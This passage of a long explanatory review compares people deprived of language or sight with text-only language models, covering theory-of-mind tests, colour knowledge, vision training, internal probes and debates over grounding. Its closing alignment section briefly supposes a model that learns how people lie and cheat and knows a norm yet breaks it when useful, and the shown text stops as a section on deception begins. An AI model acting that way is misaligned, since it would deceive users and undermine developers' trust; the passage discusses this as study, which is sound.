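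GPT-4o mostly predicted what a sensible person would do in the fruit stories and did somewhat worse with the films. Its predictions for matching fruit and film stories had a correlation of only 0.48, whereas a single consistent theory of behaviour should produce one close to 1. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general theory of how minds work. But people might not be perfectly consistent either, since waiting 85 minutes longer for a film may not be the same sort of burden as walking 50 steps. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards. Its inferences about what the character believed were much more consistent across the two sets, with a correlation of 0.78.

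Failing a test can be as misleading as passing one. Some deaf people fail false-belief tasks but cope well in everyday life. If we don't take their failures as proof that they lack a concept of belief, it would be inconsistent to draw that conclusion about a language model from one wrong answer.

Still, passing one test may be weaker evidence of related abilities in a model than in a child, so each ability needs its own test in a model. In children, related abilities, such as understanding false photographs and false beliefs, tend to develop together. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models two tests with images. One required them to allow for what another person could not see, and the other required them to describe the apparent intentions of moving triangles. No model resembled typical adults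 on both tests, and the model that was most adult-like on the triangle test made childlike mistakes about what the other person could see.

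## Learning about the visible world from words: people born blind and text-only models

People who are blind from birth learn a language at the usual age but never see much of what it describes. Their situation is closer than anyone else's to that of a text-only model. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could give a person born blind a real understanding of colour. He suggested that such a person, on hearing that marigolds are yellow, might take "yellow" for a texture.

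### Words for seeing

Early evidence against this view came from Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Landau and Gleitman studied in the 1980s. When they asked her to look, she held out her hands. When they asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put it in her pocket. She also knew that sighted people could perceive colours and that she could not. Landau and Gleitman proposed that children learn verbs like "look" and "see" partly from grammar, since people say "look at" but not "see at".

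In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) tested 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults. Each participant rated 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning, which took six to eight hours. Some verbs were about seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and others were about touch, light or sound. Another 266 sighted people each rated some of the pairs, which showed how closely two sighted groups agree.

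The blind group's average ratings matched those of the 266 sighted people about as closely as the smaller sighted group's did. For verbs of seeing, the correlations were 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the smaller sighted group. For verbs of giving off light, they were 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups separated quick looks, such as a peek or a glance, from staring, and arranged the light verbs by brightness and steadiness. For example, "blaze" and "flash" are both bright, but only a flash is brief.

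Someone might give sensible ratings just by noticing which words occur together, without knowing what they mean. Bedny and colleagues think blind people are unlikely to be doing this, partly because they can also define these verbs well. The worry is more serious for a text-only model, which has only such patterns to learn from.

### Colour and the appearance of animals

Blind people's knowledge of colour is less consistent. In earlier studies, some blind adults judged the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, placing orange between red and yellow, while others gave quite different answers. Blind people also seem to learn some odd associations through language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

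Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers also measured how easily the sighted participants could put each feature into words, using a score that was higher when people described their piles briefly and in the same terms.

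| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though "polar bears are white" is easier to say than what a bear's body is like. If they mainly remembered what others had told them, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted participants chose the parrot. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, a good guess for most land mammals.

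This explanation fits the mistakes well, but there are two others for the low score on colour. Blind people know shapes by touch, so they can connect a description of a shape with something they have felt. People may also rarely mention an object's colour when it is the expected one. Some smaller language models call bananas green, apparently for this reason.

Knowing an object's colour is also different from understanding how colour works. In research from Bedny's laboratory, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. But blind people understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). They also expect two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars. They may not use the colours they know, though. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind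 participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not sort them by colour.

### What blind people have and text-only models lack

Blind people also learn through touch, movement and hearing, so they do not depend on words for everything that sighted people learn by looking. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes properties that need sight from those, such as size and shape, that people can also learn through other senses. A blind person who has held an orange has felt something round, while a text-only model has only read the word "round".

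Experience of handling objects affects how blind people express what they know. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues asked 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers to act out words silently. The blind participants gestured less often than the sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but equally often for objects that people do handle.

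Hauptman, Keil and colleagues compared blind people directly with a language model in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, one of the few studies to do so. They asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours helped only one object in each pair serve its purpose.

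Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book, and so did GPT-4. Individual blind participants' answers correlated on average at 0.59 with the mean answers of 40 of the sighted participants, compared with 0.72 for the other 19 sighted participants. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.5 with those of both the blind participants and those 19. On the differences within each pair alone, GPT-4 agreed better with the blind group (0.60) than with the sighted group (0.23). This might mean language supports similar guesses in blind people and GPT-4, but with only 30 pairs the contrast is uncertain.

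The participants also explained their answers. One blind person said colours in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention", while a sighted person said the fairy tale books at home were colourful. GPT-4 mentioned instruction manuals "I've seen", although it had never seen one in the ordinary sense. A model trained on sighted people's writing can reproduce both their answers and their reasons, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

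Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people work out how colourful an object is from what its makers wanted. They leave open whether GPT-4 does something similar or relies on having read and stored far more text. They describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) leaves GPT-4 out of its main comparison of text-only models because OpenAI had trained it with images in mind. If GPT-4 was trained that way, its answers may not show what can be learned from text alone.

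### The H-Test

Lee and Lim's own experiment, the H-Test, became an early argument that text leaves gaps only the senses can fill. It consists of ten tasks about how written language looks or sounds. In each task, a model was given up to 50 examples sorted into two groups, then had to assign a new example to one of them. The sentences in one group might contain a stray capital letter, end with a punctuation mark or include the same word twice in a row.

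Six commercial models averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Giving the models more examples made little difference, larger models often did no better, and asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to lower the scores. Lee and Lim compared the models to Mary, a scientist in a philosophical thought experiment who knows every fact about colour vision but has never seen colour.

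The result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o did much better in the same paper, and Lee and Lim could not explain why. Leading models have since solved the puzzles with imagined letters, but they were trained on images as well as text.

But the H-Test was also a poor test of the effects of missing senses. A blind person can find a capital letter or a full stop in Braille, and both are present in the text a model receives. Models usually process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters harder to pick out. This chunking may explain some of the failures better than a lack of sight does.

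### Adding vision to models trained on text

Researchers can train a model on text, connect it to a system that processes images, and measure how much the text training helps. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 controlled experiments of this kind.

They first trained models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text alone. The text came from 16 kinds of source, including code, mathematics, academic writing, literature, law, food and general web pages. In most experiments, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so that only the choice of text varied.

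They then connected each model to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into lists of numbers. Keeping the encoder and the language model fixed, they used a million captioned images to train a small network to convert the encoder's output into a form the language model could use. Finally, they trained the system on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with images, and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

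Larger models and more text generally led to better scores, but the kind of text also mattered. Han and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a single source of text. On tasks such as counting objects and judging their positions in space, the best models had learned from code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about art or food. The result for code is more surprising than those for art and food, because only about 4% of the code passages described anything visual.

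The next experiments varied how much of the text involved reasoning in code, mathematics or science. Scores on the picture questions rose until such reasoning made up about three quarters of the text. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but a small amount helped nearly as much as a large amount. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

For perception questions, by contrast, which mainly required recognising what was in a picture or reading words in it, general web pages were the best single source of text, and no specialised kind of text helped consistently. In a separate test of whether an object was present, web pages helped most with small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues suggest that varied text mentions many minor details of a scene that more specialised text leaves out.

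Two further experiments support the distinction between reasoning and perception. In the first, the researchers repeated the comparison with three vision encoders. More reasoning text improved reasoning scores by a similar amount with each encoder, but its effect on perception varied. In the second, they removed some of the image instructions used in training. When they removed those that taught perception, scores for recognising things and reading text fell most. Removing those that taught reasoning made less difference. So the ability to reason about a picture seems to come largely from text, while the ability to make out what is in it depends more on the encoder and on later training with images.

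This evidence is limited. Models trained on different mixtures of reasoning and visual text had average scores in a narrow range, from 30.7% to 32.7%. Across 105 models, the correlation was only 0.37 between the two kinds of perception score and 0.33 between the two kinds of reasoning score, so neither perception nor reasoning is a sharply defined ability. A model can also answer some questions about pictures without using the picture, and on those questions better reasoning would raise its score without any better use of vision.

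The largest experiment fits the account less well. Han and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with a mixture chosen for language tasks and the other with more reasoning text. The second scored higher overall, 38.6% against 37.3%. It gained 2.7 percentage points on general recognition and 2.1 on reading text and charts, but only 0.7 on knowledge questions and 0.3 on the counting and spatial tasks. If reasoning text mainly improves visual reasoning, we would expect larger gains on the last two.

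### What vision adds to matched text-only models

Other experiments compare a model that gets some visual training with one that is as similar as possible but learns only from text.

Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, tested the smallest such addition. A language model normally starts with a list of random numbers for each word, which training then adjusts. Bylinina replaced some of these lists with numbers derived from pictures. The starting numbers for "banana", for example, were the average of a vision encoder's outputs for parts of images labelled "banana". The models then learned from text alone, about ten million words.

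Starting from pictures made no consistent difference to grammar, but it helped the models learn the properties of objects. On a test of such properties, they were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate than matched models that started from random numbers, and all nine versions that used pictures improved. On a second test, in which a model should give "a cucumber is green" a higher probability than "a dune is green", the gain was two to three points. It was largest for colour, which is also where blind people differed most from sighted people in the animal study.

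Bylinina could not show that the gain came from the words that had pictures, because those words were also the common ones. Among the most frequent nouns in the second test, 726 pairs had pictures for both words and only three did not. After Bylinina adjusted for frequency, the model gained about equally on pairs with and without pictured words. The pictures seem to have helped the model as a whole, but it isn't clear how.

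*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models that had already been trained on a great deal of text. The researchers further trained two versions of each model on the same scientific documents. One version learned from text that software had extracted from the pages. The other learned from images of the pages, cut into small patches, by predicting an encoder's representation of the next patch. Both versions then got the same final training and answered questions in text. The table shows their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

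| Starting model | No extra documents | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 75.1% | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5% | 30.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.7% | 43.9% | 47.1% |

Page images gave better results than extracted text with all four models, including two built for text alone. They also took about 20 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the extracted text. This is good evidence that page images can be a better source than extracted text, but weaker evidence about sight in general. Extraction can lose diagrams and garble equations, and Zhang and colleagues found little difference on material that was mostly ordinary text. The images also contain the words on the page, so the models were learning from language in both cases.

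Training with images does not always improve a model's answers to written questions. It did not help models count shapes from line coordinates in tests by Singh and colleagues. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports that models trained with images did no better than matched text-only models at distinguishing words by their sensory meaning, and sometimes did worse.

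These results are compatible because the models' visual training differed. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the contents of a page, which made them learn from the image itself. Singh and colleagues' models had been trained mainly to answer questions about images supplied with the question. That training did little to reward forming visual representations when no image was supplied.

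### Looking for colour and space inside a model

A model might contain more information about colour or layout than its answers show, so researchers also examine its internal states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each word.

Researchers can test what a text-only model has learned about colour by comparing it with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Red, for instance, is closer to orange than to green. Researchers measure the distances between the model's internal states for colour words. If pairs that are close in CIELAB also tend to be close in the model, the model has picked up some of the structure of colour. Abdou and others made this comparison in 2021, and Hauptman and colleagues cite several studies in which text-trained models reproduced the similarities between colours.

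To look for spatial information, researchers often use a linear probe. This is a simple formula that tries to read a fact from a model's internal state. Suppose the fact is how many rectangles a list of coordinates describes. For each possible answer *c*, the probe computes

score(*c*) = **w**<sub>c</sub> · **h** + *b*<sub>c</sub>

where **h** is the model's internal state, and the weights **w**<sub>c</sub> and the constant *b*<sub>c</sub> come from training the probe on examples with known answers. The probe chooses the answer with the highest score. If it is right much more often than chance on new examples, the internal state contains information about the number of rectangles.

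A probe can succeed by using superficial cues, such as the length of the text. Singh and colleagues therefore also trained probes on a model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Probes on the trained models did much better, so training on text had given those models some information about the shapes. The probes did about equally well on models with and without image training. A second kind of probe, which matched each list of coordinates to the right drawing, gave the same result.

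Even a successful probe shows only that the model has the information, and the model may not use it, just as the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit did not sort by colour. In a study cited by Singh and colleagues, Lepori and others gave language models a sequence of steps through a hidden layout. The models' internal states came to reflect the layout, but the models largely failed to use it.

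To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes, as Dai and Fan did with counting. In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues gave a model only the coordinates of shapes and trained it to reproduce the internal states it would have had with the drawing. The model became better at counting the shapes, although they had not trained it to count. So a more visual internal state can help with a written problem, even though ordinary image training had not produced such a state.

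### Do text and image models converge?

The resemblance between language models and image models has led some researchers to propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow and learn from more varied data, their internal states become more alike, whether they learn from text or images. On this view, text and images are both partial records of the same world, and a good enough model could recover the world's structure from either.

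To test this, Han and colleagues took images and captions from Wikipedia. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then found the 20 nearest neighbours of each image and of each caption, meaning the items whose internal states were most similar. The alignment score is

score = (1/*N*) Σ |*A*<sub>i</sub> ∩ *B*<sub>i</sub>| / *k*

where *N* is the number of image–caption pairs, *k* is 20, and *A*<sub>i</sub> and *B*<sub>i</sub> are the neighbours of image *i* and of its caption. If an image and its caption have five neighbours in common, that pair scores 5/20, or 0.25. The language model never sees the images, so a high score means that it has grouped the captions much as the vision model has grouped the pictures.

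Alignment generally rose with the share of reasoning text in the language models' training data, peaked at 75%, and fell at 100%. Han and colleagues hypothesize that code and mathematics share an orderly structure with visual scenes, but that a model also needs ordinary vocabulary to connect this structure with particular things. The fall at 100% suggests that learning abstract structure well is not enough.

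Zhang and colleagues measured how closely one model, Qwen 3.5, aligns images with their texts, using 100 pairs from scientific documents. On average, an image and its text shared 39.5% of their ten nearest neighbours before the training on page images and 49.6% afterwards, compared with about 10% expected by chance. But Qwen 3.5 had already learned from images, so this does not show that a text-only model would develop the same structure.

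Similar neighbours can also reflect something as coarse as a shared topic. Two photographs of castles resemble each other, and so do two captions about castles, so a language model could match a vision model on this measure without encoding which tower is on the left.

It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from the people who describe it. Lupyan and colleagues argue that predicting text teaches a model about the world as people experience it, including relationships between things they perceive. Sighted people wrote most of that text, and their words group things partly by appearance. A text-only model that groups things as a vision model does may therefore be relying on what sighted people saw.

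## Arguments from the human evidence to text-trained AI

Researchers and commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from much the same human evidence. Some cite deaf homesigners to argue that language makes general intelligence possible, while others cite aphasia and brain scans to argue that a model of language will never think. The debate has also revived the much older argument that nothing can think without senses.

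### Words as ready-made abstractions

Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language may be a cause of human-like intelligence and not just one of its products. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The vocabulary of a language consists of useful abstractions, such as exact numbers, that many people worked out over generations.
2. Learning these abstractions from other people is much easier than inventing them.
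3. A powerful learner that has to predict what people will write next will pick up the abstractions and how they relate to one another.
4. So such a learner, whether a brain or a neural network, gains general abilities from language.

Nicaraguan homesigners have not developed reliable number symbols, even though they live among people who count. This is good evidence that such abstractions are hard to invent. Names also help hearing people, who learn categories more easily from the same experience with a set of things if the categories have names.

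Human studies cannot establish the claim about prediction, because it concerns machines. Lupyan and colleagues instead cite abilities that models gain during training. One is the ability to understand "John loves Mary" if you understand "Mary loves John". Many researchers thought a learner would need this kind of ability before it could learn a language, but language models start without it and develop it from text.

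The argument works better for some abilities than for others. "Nine" has a fixed place in a list, and a learner who masters the list has most of what it needs. A reader who sees the word "thinks" learns that someone has a belief, but must still infer the belief from the story. The models that Trott and colleagues tested had learned how writers use the word, but were worse than people at inferring the belief.

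Lupyan and colleagues also predict that networks trained without language will match the intelligence of other animals but do poorly at analogies, a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and skills that have nothing to do with survival. The most direct test would compare such networks with language-trained ones on tasks that need no words.

### Compression and the test of video models

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, thinks the history of AI already provides a comparison of this kind:

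1. Only AI systems with extensive language training reason well across many domains, such as physical objects, number and other people's goals.
2. The best explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail, which makes prediction a manageable computation.
3. So learning a language can transform what a system can do, and it may have transformed human minds too.

For example, the message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12 million bits. The video also shows the thief's face and how the lock broke, but nearly all its data is irrelevant to someone who only needs to know that the bicycle is gone.

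The amount of data is only part of the explanation. Rothschild acknowledges that the difficulty of prediction depends on how probable the possibilities are as well as how many there are. Most video frames are nearly identical to the one before, so a program can predict most of the picture without understanding anything. This may be a bigger problem for learning from video than the amount of data. A model can do well by predicting the pavement and the light correctly, and inferring that the man with the bolt cutters is stealing the bicycle improves its predictions very little. In a written account, the theft makes up much more of what there is to predict.

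Video systems struggled to continue a scene sensibly when Rothschild drafted the paper in 2024, but they have since improved a great deal. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. Across 18,384 videos from Veo 3 and its predecessor, they found that Veo 3 could simulate floating and falling objects and do many tasks it was not specifically trained to do. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor. It could also line up one to nine animals in a row, with the right number in up to 93% of cases within ten attempts.

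These scores are less impressive than they look, because they count the best of ten attempts. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved them only 14% of the time would still succeed at least once in ten tries with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.14)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.78

Lining up animals is also closer to matching objects in view, which the Pirahã did almost perfectly without number words, than to counting.

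Rothschild says the claim about language-trained systems would be refuted by a video model with no language-based training whose videos showed good reasoning about causes, numbers and people's goals. A program that learned new games as quickly as people do would also refute it.

Veo 3 does not meet the first condition, because it follows written instructions, which a language model rewrites before the video model starts. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes from a picture by itself, so the video model must have contributed something to the maze solutions. Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with text characters, and worse on large ones.

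Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Meet Language Models*, gave the language model Gemini 3 Flash access to Helios, a video model that could show what might happen next. Gemini received the starting position of a puzzle, such as a maze, and answered questions about the solution, but it often did not use Helios. When the researchers supplied a video for every question, accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell, because a video could look plausible and still be wrong.

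Zhou and colleagues then trained a model to decide when to request a video and whether to believe it. It scored about ten percentage points above the baseline on both puzzles and questions about real scenes, though some of this gain may have come from practice with similar questions. The language-trained model still checks the videos and chooses the answer, which fits Rothschild's view. But Helios also takes written prompts, so the experiment does not show what a system without language could do.

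The premise therefore still holds as stated, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first seems. Companies have good commercial reasons to build video models that customers can instruct in words, so the lack of a general reasoner without language may partly reflect what they choose to build. It is also hard to give a system without language a wide range of tasks, because nobody can tell it what to do. In a May 2026 version of the paper, Rothschild mentions V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns from video, and judges that such systems would not significantly change the argument. A fair test would need a video model without captions or written prompts, built with the same resources as a leading language model.

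Rothschild calls language models a "possibility proof" that a system can learn to reason from language, but cautions that children may do it differently. A model also learns language and an enormous amount of information together, so its abilities may come as much from what people have written as from the compactness of words. Language-deprived people likewise miss out on both language and the information it carries.

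### Separate brain areas for language and thought

Mahowald and colleagues take the brain evidence as a reason not to confuse fluency with thought. They distinguish formal competence, getting the language right, from functional competence, using it to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing to say "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", even though the noun nearer the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Functional competence also requires reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding people, which rely largely on brain areas outside the language network.

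It follows that a fluent model may reason badly and still be a good model of grammar. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to human level in English grammar but uneven in everything else. For example, models could recognise "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English but, when told that the syntax was better, had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too. Newer models have overcome many of the failures they listed, such as GPT-3's trouble adding three-digit numbers.

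"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" leaves open the possibility that a model could learn to think from text. People put so much of what they know into words that a text-only model could, in principle, acquire much of functional competence. The paper predicts that a successful model will need separate parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, which engineers could build in or which could develop during training.

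Benjamin Riley, who runs a venture called Cognitive Resonance, drew a much stronger conclusion in a 2025 essay in The Verge. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes the central claim, that "human thinking is largely independent of human language". The argument has three steps:

1. People can think without language, and their brains handle the two separately.
2. Chatbots are, at their core, models of language.
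3. So chatbots imitate the way people communicate, and do not think.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is about where thinking happens in a person, not how much of it a learner could recover from text. The blogger rollofthedice2 makes this point in *The Larger Language Mistake*, using Riley's main source. Fedorenko and colleagues say that language reflects human thought, and a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects.

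Chess players presumably do not choose their moves with whatever part of the brain writes down "knight to f3", but anyone who tried to predict the next move in thousands of written games would learn a good deal about chess. Similarly, Baumgartner and colleagues' small models formed an internal layout of the grid as they learned to predict written routes.

Lupyan and colleagues add an example from language models. These models develop specialised circuits for matching verbs to their subjects, and they probably use quite different mechanisms to diagnose a patient. That difference doesn't show that diagnosis is independent of language, since the models learned it from text.

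Riley also points out that a person who loses language can still think, while a language model without language is nothing. This is true, but it shows only that the model depends on language. As rollofthedice2 replies, a brain without neural activity would be nothing either.

A better objection is that people know how to do things they cannot put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Rollofthedice2 answers that a reader can infer what riding involves from a detailed description. That may be enough to answer questions about cycling, but probably not to ride a bicycle.

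Riley also predicts that language models will only ever recombine what people have already written, because new ideas come from dissatisfaction with old ones. The AI systems that proved open theorems in 2026 are strong evidence against such a limit for systems built around language models, but their training included more than text.

### Whether thought needs senses

An argument from grounding would apply to text-only models even if they passed every test. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets it out like this:

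1. Language models have no senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models have no genuine thought.

Aristotle and Hume both held versions of the second premise. In AI, it is closely related to the "symbol grounding problem", which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. An example of the problem is how the symbol "red" can mean anything to a system that has never seen anything red.

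Chalmers rejects this premise by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna had imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still know that he existed. That man has senses but is not using them. Chalmers goes further and imagines an AI system with no inputs that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that we should accept it as possible unless we have a specific reason not to.

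Some psychologists think that people build all their concepts out of sensory experience, and some philosophers think that all thought depends on the body or on a person's surroundings. Chalmers gives much the same reply to each view. Some concepts plausibly depend on these things, as "red" depends on sight, but it is much less plausible that "two" does. Even if every human concept depended on the senses, the concepts of another kind of thinker might not.

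There is no human case that tests whether thought can develop without any senses. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing after birth, and she still had touch, taste and smell. Chalmers thinks that a person born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think. The argument therefore depends on machines being different from people in this respect. A critic could say that we can easily imagine a machine printing a proof, but that it is much less clear we are imagining one that understands it.

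A language model is closer to what Chalmers calls a "pure thinker/talker", which can also receive and produce language. Language gives it much more to think about. It could think about Barack Obama, for instance, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. But its grasp of "red", of walking and arguably of space would be incomplete.

These limits might never show up in a written test. Chalmers expects that adding senses would not improve a powerful model's answers to written questions if the model could already get the same information from text. Zhang and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because the text they extracted left out some of what the page images showed. By contrast, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Their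 prediction is hard to refute, because a defender can always ask for a more sensitive test.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that a system can learn to predict without grounding, but argues that a system that only manipulates symbols can't value one state of affairs over another, and so can't be motivated. A chess program seems to be a counterexample, since it has no senses but ranks positions by the rules for winning. One could reply that the program is grounded because the board is its environment, but then grounding wouldn't require perception, and a text-only model might be grounded too.

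Chalmers does not argue that language models actually think, only that a lack of senses is a poor reason to deny it.

### Comparing language-deprived people with text-only models

It is tempting to assume that if people fail at something without language, a model that has language will succeed. This does not follow, because the ability may need something else as well. Homesigners have experience of the world but no shared language, while text-only models have language but no such experience. In a simplified picture, there are four possibilities:

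- If an ability needs only language, the people fail and the models succeed.
- If it needs only experience, the people succeed and the models fail.
- If it needs both, the people and the models both fail.
- If either is enough, both succeed.

The table places five abilities accordingly. Each entry names the side on which the evidence is weak.

| | Text-only models succeed | Text-only models fall short | No fair test of models |
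|---|---|---|---|
| Language-deprived people succeed | Small sets (weak for models) | Perspective-taking (weak for models) | |
| Language-deprived people fail | Exact number (weak for models) | False belief (weak for both) | Spatial combination (weak for people) |

**Small sets.** Homesigners reliably gave the right number for up to three visible objects, but made some mistakes when objects were hidden. A typical language model can count a row of 50 letters. But many of the models tested were trained on more than text, and counting letters in a prompt differs from tracking objects.

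The human failure at **exact number** is the best-supported entry in the table, although IC, who had number symbols, could count. The models count exactly only up to a limit.

**Perspective-taking.** The homesigners could mostly tell how a toy truck looked from the other side of a table. Text-trained models have had trouble with written versions of such problems, but this could be because the models were too small or the descriptions were hard to follow.

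The homesigners failed false-belief tests, but so did about half of the unschooled hearing adults. Models trained only to predict text mostly did worse than people on these tests. The leading models of 2026 would belong in the first column if they had learned from text alone.

**Spatial combination** means using a landmark together with the shape of a space. The human evidence comes mainly from IC, who had some language, and from first-cohort signers, who had an early form of a language. A written version of the task would usually reveal the answer, so there is no good basis for putting the models in either column.

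The placement of exact number fits Lupyan and colleagues' argument, and that of perspective-taking fits a view that stresses grounding. But one weak example each gives either view little support. The entries for models could also change with better training, without any change in what people need language for.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A large text-only model has read far more words than any person has ever heard, so it is not simply comparable to a person without senses. Mahowald and colleagues describe a competition for models that learn from at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the age of ten. One of these models scored 86% on a test of grammar, compared with 89% for people. The large models behind most of the results on beliefs and counting learned from far more text, often trillions of tokens. Even one trillion tokens, at three tokens per word, would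 be more than 3,000 times the competition's limit. A model can therefore learn grammar from about as many words as a child might hear, but the larger models' successes do not show that it could learn to reason about beliefs or count from that amount.

Children, on the other hand, start with far more built-in structure than language models, as Rothschild notes. This structure includes the two early number systems. Children also have bodies, so a child who wonders whether adding a stone changes the count can add one and see. A model in training cannot try anything out, but it reads about what happened when people did. This may be why models learn things about causes that, as Lupyan and colleagues point out, many researchers thought no one could learn by observation alone.

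The most important difference may be that the people who wrote a model's training text already had the abilities. They could count, see, find their way around and work out what others believed, and their writing contains the results. The first deaf pupils in Managua had no such record to learn from and had to create a language among themselves. A model's success therefore shows that a learner can recover an ability from the writing of people who have it, but not that language could produce the ability in the first place.

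Researchers could narrow this gap by training one model on ordinary writing and another on the same writing without number words or numerals, then testing whether each can exactly reproduce sets of various sizes. If only the first could, that result would be much closer to the human comparisons than anything in the table, though the second model's text would probably still contain traces of counting in passages about money, dates and music.

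## Which alignment properties text-only training might supply

An AI system is aligned if it acts on the aims and norms that its developers and users intend. The studies of language deprivation measured people's skills with numbers, space and beliefs. They did not test anything like alignment, so any conclusion about it from these studies is an inference. Experiments on models give more direct evidence, because researchers can change a model's training text and then see how it behaves.

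### Knowing a norm and acting on it

People write laws, advice columns, complaints and novels about betrayal, and a network that learns to predict this writing will learn a great deal about what people think is right. It will also learn how people lie, cheat and make excuses, because they write about that too. But just as someone can know that a promise is binding and still break it, a system can learn a norm without acting on it, especially when breaking the norm would be useful.

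Learning to resemble people does not guarantee good conduct either. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people across many psychology experiments and finds that models match people better before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) than after it. The paper calls this resemblance "behavioral alignment". A model that cheated as often as people do would be perfectly aligned in that sense, though its developers would not want it to cheat at all.

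Adult homesigners are sociable and get on well with others, yet they failed explicit false-belief tests. A language model might show the reverse pattern, explaining a norm perfectly but ignoring it when acting. This is only an analogy, because a false-belief test does not measure knowledge of norms.

Nobody seems to have studied moral judgement in homesigners or late first-language learners. The nearest evidence is about moral emotions in Dutch-speaking children with cochlear implants, most of whom had missed hearing speech for only their first year or two. *Preliminary findings on associations between moral emotions and social behavior* (Ketelaar, Wiefferink et al., 2015) compared 60 such children with 184 hearing children, all aged one to five. In one task, the wheels came off the experimenter's toy car while the child was playing with it. Observers then scored signs of shame or guilt,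 such as looking away or slumping.

On a scale from 0 to 2, the children with implants averaged 0.19 for shame and guilt, and the hearing children averaged 0.41. The children with implants also showed less pride when they succeeded. But the experimenters rated both groups as equally cooperative, at 1.62 out of 2. Children can apparently cooperate without showing much guilt, although they may feel guilt that an observer cannot see. Among the children with implants, general language skills did not predict moral emotions, so the study gives little reason to think that a lack of language caused the difference.

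### Belief reasoning in explanation and deception

Explaining something well and lying both require a speaker to work out what the listener does not know.

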